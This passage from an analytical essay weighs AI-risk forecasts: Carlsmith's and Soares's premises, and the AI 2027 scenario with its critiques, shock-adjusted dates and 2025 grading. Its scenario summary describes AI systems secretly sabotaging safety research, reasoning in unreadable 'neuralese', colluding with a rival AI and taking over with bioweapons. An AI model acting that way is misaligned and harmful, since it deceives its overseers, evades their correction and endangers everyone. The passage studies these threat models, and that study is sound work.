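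The case for the geometric mean is stronger when combining forecasts from different people, because it stops a single high answer from dominating. Froolow's figures came from people's opinions, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether he was pooling forecasts or averaging over possible worlds. He defended his choice only weakly. His main point was that the whole distribution matters more than any average, because the same overall risk could come from moderate risk in every possible world or very high risk in a few. The difference can affect which research is most useful. For example, if most of the risk comes from worlds where alignment is hard, it may be worth paying a lot to find out whether we live in one.

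### How much the premises matter

Soares's six-premise total is about 13 times Carlsmith's, while his own three-premise total is only 1.1 times his six-premise total. The number of stages therefore explains little of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith, although a habit of choosing middling probabilities could still have affected Carlsmith's numbers. The largest differences are at the fifth premise, where Soares's probability is 2.4 times Carlsmith's, and the third, where it is 2.3 times Carlsmith's. Together they account for a factor of about five.

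On the third premise, Carlsmith gives some weight to the possibility that AI systems will mostly do what people train them to do. He also expects years of work with increasingly capable systems, which would let researchers learn from real failures. Soares expects the important problems to appear only when a system starts operating in the real world, and thinks developers won't have enough time to solve them in advance.

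The fifth premise depends on whether people can recover after AI has caused $1 trillion of damage. Soares predicts that they would waste the warning, as he believes governments did after the pandemic by failing to stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith points to the strong public reaction to nuclear accidents that did much less damage, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he would expect research bans and intense international cooperation.

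Soares agrees that a disaster like that might change people's minds, but doubts it will happen. He thinks few systems would be capable enough to do such damage and still too weak to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this and considered raising his fifth probability. Raising it from 40% to Soares's 95% would bring Carlsmith's total to 12.2%. The right number depends on how quickly AI improves, since slower progress would give people more time to learn from systems that can cause great harm but can't yet take over.

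## Judging a detailed scenario: AI 2027

Carlsmith's six premises don't mention any particular company, country or invention. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, who had reviewed Carlsmith's work, published a much more detailed story about the same danger with four co-authors, including characters and a plot. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research, become far more capable than people and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030. Almost a million people visited the story's website in its first few weeks.

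### The story and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up AI research. By early 2026, its system Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. China steals the next system, Agent-2, in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain uses thousands of copies of Agent-2 to build Agent-3, which can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can. Each system then helps to build a better one, and AI passes four milestones in nine months:

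| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, faster and more cheaply than the best human coder | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the other thinking in AI research as well | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Every mental task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

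The authors estimated how long each gap between milestones would last if only humans worked on the software, then shortened that estimate to allow for help from AI. In the story, this help makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 4 times as fast as usual in March 2027 and about 50 times as fast in September.

Safety researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging some of their work. Somebody leaks their memo to the New York Times, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals, the American and Chinese AI systems make a secret deal, and the resulting system kills most people with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer kind of system and people stay in control. The authors wrote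 the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and added the slowdown to show how things might go better.

AI 2027 was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next, one period at a time, from the present to an ending. The draft was then thrown away and the process repeated, many times. The scenario also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

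Choosing the most likely event at each step doesn't always produce the most likely story. Suppose a company has a 60% chance of releasing a new system, after which its rivals are equally likely to respond in any of three ways. It has a 40% chance of keeping the system secret, in which case its rivals do nothing. A writer who chooses the release because it is more likely ends up with a story that has a 20% probability, while the story in which the system stays secret has a 40% probability.

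*AI 2027* didn't follow this method strictly. In the AXRP podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On the most important points, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how involved governments would get, they tried to choose what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in many smaller details that they knew were improbable.

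### Eight conditions at 5% each

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of the AI industry, thinks the story depends on a series of long shots. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, complains that the authors never give each one a probability and multiply them. His own examples include making AI reliable, particular political decisions, particular motives in future machines, and humans who go down without a fight. He doesn't list every condition, but he supposes that there are eight, that each has a 5% chance, and that they are independent:

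0.05⁸ = 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 4 in 100 billion. He calls the 5% generous, "perhaps to the point of being ridiculous", and says he assumes independence for simplicity.

Marcus applies this number to a very specific outcome in which, within the next decade, a bloodless coup leads to domesticated human-like animals in glorified cages replacing all of us. He takes this from the last scene of the race ending, set in 2035, where bioengineered creatures sit in offices and approve of everything the AI does. He concludes that the chance of this outcome is "indistinguishable from zero".

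He also holds that the whole scenario fails if any one step doesn't happen. Elsewhere in the same essay he makes a weaker claim, that a late step delays the rest of the timeline. The two claims have very different consequences. If AI systems that are great at AI research arrive two years later than in the story, all the later dates are wrong, but a superhuman coder and a takeover could still follow.

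Independence makes an enormous difference to a product of eight small numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI progress is as fast as in the story, in which case each condition has an independent 50% chance, and that otherwise none of the conditions can happen. Each condition alone still has a 5% chance, as Marcus assumes. The probability of all eight is now

0.1 × 0.5⁸ = 0.00039,

or 0.04%, which is ten million times his answer. It is still less than one in a thousand, so Marcus can be right that the exact ending won't happen even if his number is far too low.

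### Which events each outcome needs

Few people who worry about AI 2027 are worried about human-like creatures in offices. The procedure for finding key steps starts by fixing the outcome, and readers of this story could reasonably care about any of three: a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, superintelligence by the end of 2027, or AI taking permanent control from humanity by 2035. Each needs different parts of the story:

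| Event in the story | Superhuman coder by end of 2027 | Superintelligence by end of 2027 | AI takeover by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain is several months ahead of its rivals | Incidental | Incidental | Incidental |
| AI can do all the coding in AI research by March 2027 | Key step, but December would do | Key step, but the date could move a little | Key step, but the date could move by years |
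| Agent-3 reasons without writing its thoughts in words | Incidental | Incidental | Key step if widened to "people fail to notice or correct the AI's goals" |
| China steals Agent-2 | Incidental | Incidental | Incidental if developers would race anyway |
| AI help makes research many times faster | Incidental | Key step | Key step if widened to "AI becomes able to overpower humanity" |
| Agent-4's goals conflict with people's | Incidental | Incidental | Key step |
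| The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 | Incidental | Key step if widened to "nobody stops AI research for long" | Key step if widened to "people keep giving such systems power" |
| The American and Chinese systems make a deal | Incidental | Incidental | Incidental |
| AI releases biological weapons in 2030 | Incidental | Incidental | Incidental |

Agent-3's wordless reasoning is a detail that matters for one outcome and not another. The system passes long lists of numbers back to itself instead of sentences, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call "neuralese." They say other methods might do the same job, such as artificial languages that people find hard to read. They also accept that the first systems to automate AI research might still reason in mostly honest English. Reasoning in English wouldn't prevent a superhuman coder, but it would make bad goals much easier to notice, and they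 say it would make their story more optimistic.

A takeover doesn't require Agent-4's exact goals, since many other goals would also conflict with human control. Lifland recalls giving those exact goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%, because it is so hard to predict what an AI's goals will be. Similarly, he says the story needed some mechanism, such as the biological weapons, but he thinks disaster would follow without them once everyone deferred to misaligned systems that ran everything. Yudkowsky and Soares defended their own story about an AI called Sable in the same way.

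Marcus's calculation therefore applies to the full race ending and hardly at all to superhuman coding, which needs none of the political events or machine motives on his list. AI 2027 was published with direct forecasts of superhuman coding as well as the story. Marcus found that only one of the three forecasters was even 50% confident of a superhuman coder by 2027, and that all three allowed for it arriving much later, even after 2050. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats 2027 as certain, but a probability somewhat below one half is still far higher than 4 in 100 billion.

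A takeover by 2035 requires about five broad steps once the incidental details are removed. Five steps at 5% each would still give a probability of about 1 in 3 million, but a critic has to show that 5% is the right number for the broad versions. Much of Marcus's evidence is about speed. He doubts that developers could make AI agents reliable within six months, and points out that people promised driverless cars for everyone by 2017. These are good reasons to doubt the dates in the story, but weaker reasons to doubt that the same things will happen by 2035. Marcus says he can't promise that AI with general human abilities won't arrive within ten years. He also doubts that AI would ever turn against people, which applies to a takeover at any date.

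Whether superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 depends above all on how much AI speeds up research. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that reaching it without AI help would take about a hundred years of research, and in their scenario it takes about one. Steve Newman, who writes about AI, objected that every part of the research process would have to speed up by a similar amount. He was applying Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes 95% of the work almost instantaneous but can't speed up the other 5%, the research still takes about five years. To cut it to about one year, AI would have to make 99% of the work almost instantaneous.

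The authors endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argued that once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything they do, no task is left that only humans can do. He accepted that computing power for experiments could be an important limit, but thought that much better judgment about which experiments to run could make a fixed amount of it more than 100 times as useful. That figure is uncertain because he extrapolated it from the difference between average and excellent human researchers. Whether he is right matters far more to this outcome than any theft by China.

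### Why a story without shocks runs early

Soon after publication, a writer called Yitzi published an alternative story in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the boom in AI research into the next decade. The AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario, answered him and other critics in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. The group agreed that such a delay could happen, and used it to explain why their median date was later than the date in their story.

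Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance. Each one will probably not happen, so a writer who chooses the likelier event every time leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the probability that at least one happens is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657,

or 66%. In reality, a war over Taiwan would probably crash the stock market. If the war and the crash always came together, the figure would fall to 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

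With some invented delays, we can see how this separates the likeliest date from the median. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2027 if there are no shocks, and that unrest delays it by one year, a crash by two and a war by four:

| Independent shocks that happen | Probability | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 2027 |
| Unrest only | 14.7% | 2028 |
| Crash only | 14.7% | 2029 |
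| Unrest and crash | 6.3% | 2030 |
| War only | 14.7% | 2031 |
| War with one or both of the others | 15.3% | 2032 to 2034 |

The story with no shocks is more than twice as likely as any other in the table, and 2027 is by far the most likely year. But superintelligence has a 51% chance of arriving in 2029 or later, so the median is 2029. The first row is a reasonable choice for someone who wants a single story, but the median is usually better as a date to plan around.

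Surprises can also speed up research, but they can delay an event by much longer than they can bring it forward. As of April 2025, a breakthrough could make an event expected at the end of 2027 happen less than three years early, while a war or a ban could delay it by decades.

Lifland describes another version of the problem, in which something extremely strange has a 3% chance of happening each month. It most likely won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%. He thinks that he and his co-authors probably should have included more strange events. But critics could then have picked out each one and said, correctly, that it was very unlikely. A writer could partly avoid this criticism by saying only that something sets progress back by a year. This is less vivid than describing a war,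 but much more probable than any particular cause of delay.

### The date in the title

The date in the story was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, but his median had moved to 2028 by the time they published it. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Lifland said changing the dates would have meant a lot of rewriting, and everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to it.

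Some critics think a story with exact dates makes its authors look more confident than they are. Marcus compares AI 2027 with the Linda problem, because people like vivid scenarios and are bad at judging their probability. He also says its graphs and citations make fiction look like science. Another critic told Lifland that AI 2027 had enough disclaimers and that more wouldn't help, because the whole project's precise, academic appearance contradicted them. Others worried that if 2027 passes without superintelligence, people may dismiss the warning completely, even though the authors thought a later date more likely than not.

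Lifland has defended using the most likely year, as long as it isn't at an extreme of the forecast and the authors are open about the choice. In the podcast interview, he says they wrote two endings partly to avoid seeming too sure of either. Both precautions are reasonable, but they don't seem to have been enough. In November 2025, the authors added a note near the top of *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, they explain that they don't know when anyone will build such AI, that 2027 was their most likely year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Most people who hear about the story will learn its title but never see the note.

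### Scoring a scenario

Asking whether a long scenario came true as a whole would be pointless. If a story contains 100 independent details, each with a 70% chance of being right, its author should expect about 70 to be right. The chance that all 100 are right is about 3 in 10 million billion. A fairer score also accounts for how likely the author said each detail was. Under that score, if Agent-4's exact goals turn out to be wrong, that won't count against Lifland, who thought they probably would be.

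The order of events and their timing need separate scores. If every milestone takes 50% longer than predicted, the order will be right even though every date is wrong. Readers who want to know when to expect superintelligence will care most about timing. The order may matter more to someone deciding which safety problems to study first.

Kokotajlo had already written one scenario that people can now compare with events. In August 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog, describes AI 2027 as its promised sequel. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the earlier story got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. They list four correct predictions, all made more than a year before the release of ChatGPT:

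- AI systems would work through problems in written steps, a method now called chain-of-thought.
- Developers would get better answers by letting a system use more computing power while it answers.
- Governments would place sweeping controls on exports of AI chips.
- Companies would spend $100 million on training a single system.

These predictions are impressive for 2021, and they cover the kind of general developments a useful forecast should get right. But the list includes only successes. To judge the whole story, someone would have to go through every prediction in it, including the wrong ones, and record when each was supposed to happen. The list also comes from a team that includes Kokotajlo and had a new scenario to promote.

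Independent judges may eventually compare the two scenarios. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet the AI Futures Project that by April 2028 the new scenario will have proved less accurate than the old one. The project wins $800 if the new one is at least as accurate and loses $100 if it isn't, so it should expect to profit if it has more than a 1 in 9 chance of winning. In its post about the bet, the project joked that it was "basically giving money away to Jan". The judges will come from a list that includes Tetlock, two other people and the three best AI systems of the day.

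### Grading the predictions for 2025

AI 2027 contains many predictions that anyone can check. For example, it predicted that by the middle of 2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked such predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they divided the actual rate of change by the predicted rate. If a score stood at 70% and was predicted to reach 80% a year later, a rise to 76.5% in that year would count as 65% of the predicted pace.

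*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that, by its main measures, AI progress in 2025 ran at 58 to 66% of the pace in the scenario, and it used 65% as a summary. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was surprisingly slow. The summary figure comes from grouping similar predictions into categories before averaging. Counting every prediction separately would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the report considered that a worse guide.

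The choice matters to the dates. The story covers 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027, and 33 months to the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives. At 65% of the pace, these periods take 32 and 51 months, which matches the project's own range of late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation with the other two averages gives earlier dates:

| Average used | Pace | Reaching the story's January 2027 | Reaching the story's superintelligence |
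|---|---|---|---|
| Project's summary figure | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of separate predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of separate predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

These dates all assume that the pace of 2025 continues. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, so they moved their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Even the end of that range puts superintelligence only about two and a half years later than in the story. Marcus had said that the story underestimated how much time people have "by years if not decades".

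The prediction about how much AI tools speed up researchers may have received too low a grade because the authors were wrong about its starting point. After they published the story, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, released a study in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained in a reply to a reader that the speed-up in early 2025 had therefore been smaller than the authors thought. By late 2025, it had only reached the level they had assumed for the start of the year. Suppose they believed that AI was making research 10% faster and predicted 20% by the end of the year. If the true figures were 0% and 10%, the increase was as large as they predicted, but someone measuring from the mistaken starting point would see no progress.

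The authors graded their own predictions and had to choose how to group them, which starting points to use, and which predictions were exact enough to include. But they used the less flattering average as their main figure and published all the quantitative predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so others can redo the calculation.

Independent gradings are harder to find. A reader of the project's blog asked a chatbot for an updated figure and got 70% for March 2026, with a range of 60 to 80%, but the chatbot had started from the project's 65%. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which the research institute Epoch AI wrote with the AI Futures Project, covers the same year. It compares the results of a public survey with what happened, but doesn't grade the story.

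An outside grader has gone through the claims in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay about the arrival of superintelligence, one at a time in a two-year scorecard of the same name. The grader marks as wrong the claim that secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting lead, because Chinese systems are only about three to six months behind. The claim that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 remains open, and the claims about superintelligence are pending. The grader also refused to count two claims as successes despite favourable headlines. An outsider could grade AI 2027 the same way, preferably adding a measure of pace, since a label such as "wrong" doesn't distinguish an event that came six months late from one that never happened.

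None of the four main milestones in AI 2027 was due before March 2027, so grading the scenario's predictions for 2025 can't test the order of the milestones or the most important claim, that AI will make AI research many times faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than the rest because it mostly extends existing trends. Accurate predictions through 2026 should raise a reader's trust in their judgment, but would be only weak evidence about what goals AI systems will have or whether a committee will vote to stop using those systems.

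### Forecasts since publication

The authors' forecasts have moved both earlier and later since April 2025. In the February 2026 grading, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about one year after coding is fully automated, and Lifland about two.

Two months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast by a similar amount. These forecasts are for an "automated coder", which the project defines as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This differs slightly from the superhuman coder in the story, so a small difference between an old date and a new one may come from the definition.

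The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the expected dates slightly earlier again, and its authors felt somewhat more confident because they had better evidence and a better model. Kokotajlo's median for automating coding is still more than a year later than the story's date of March 2027, but close to the 2028 he had in mind when he published the story.

The AI 2027 team has also bet on the superhuman coder as the scenario defines it. Diego Basch, a sceptic who answered the team's call for bets, will pay the team $100 if one exists by the end of 2028 and receive $100 if not. The outcome doesn't depend on the scenario's other events, such as China's theft or the committee's vote. Basch can win even if every company is using AI to write most of its code by then, because that would not meet the definition.
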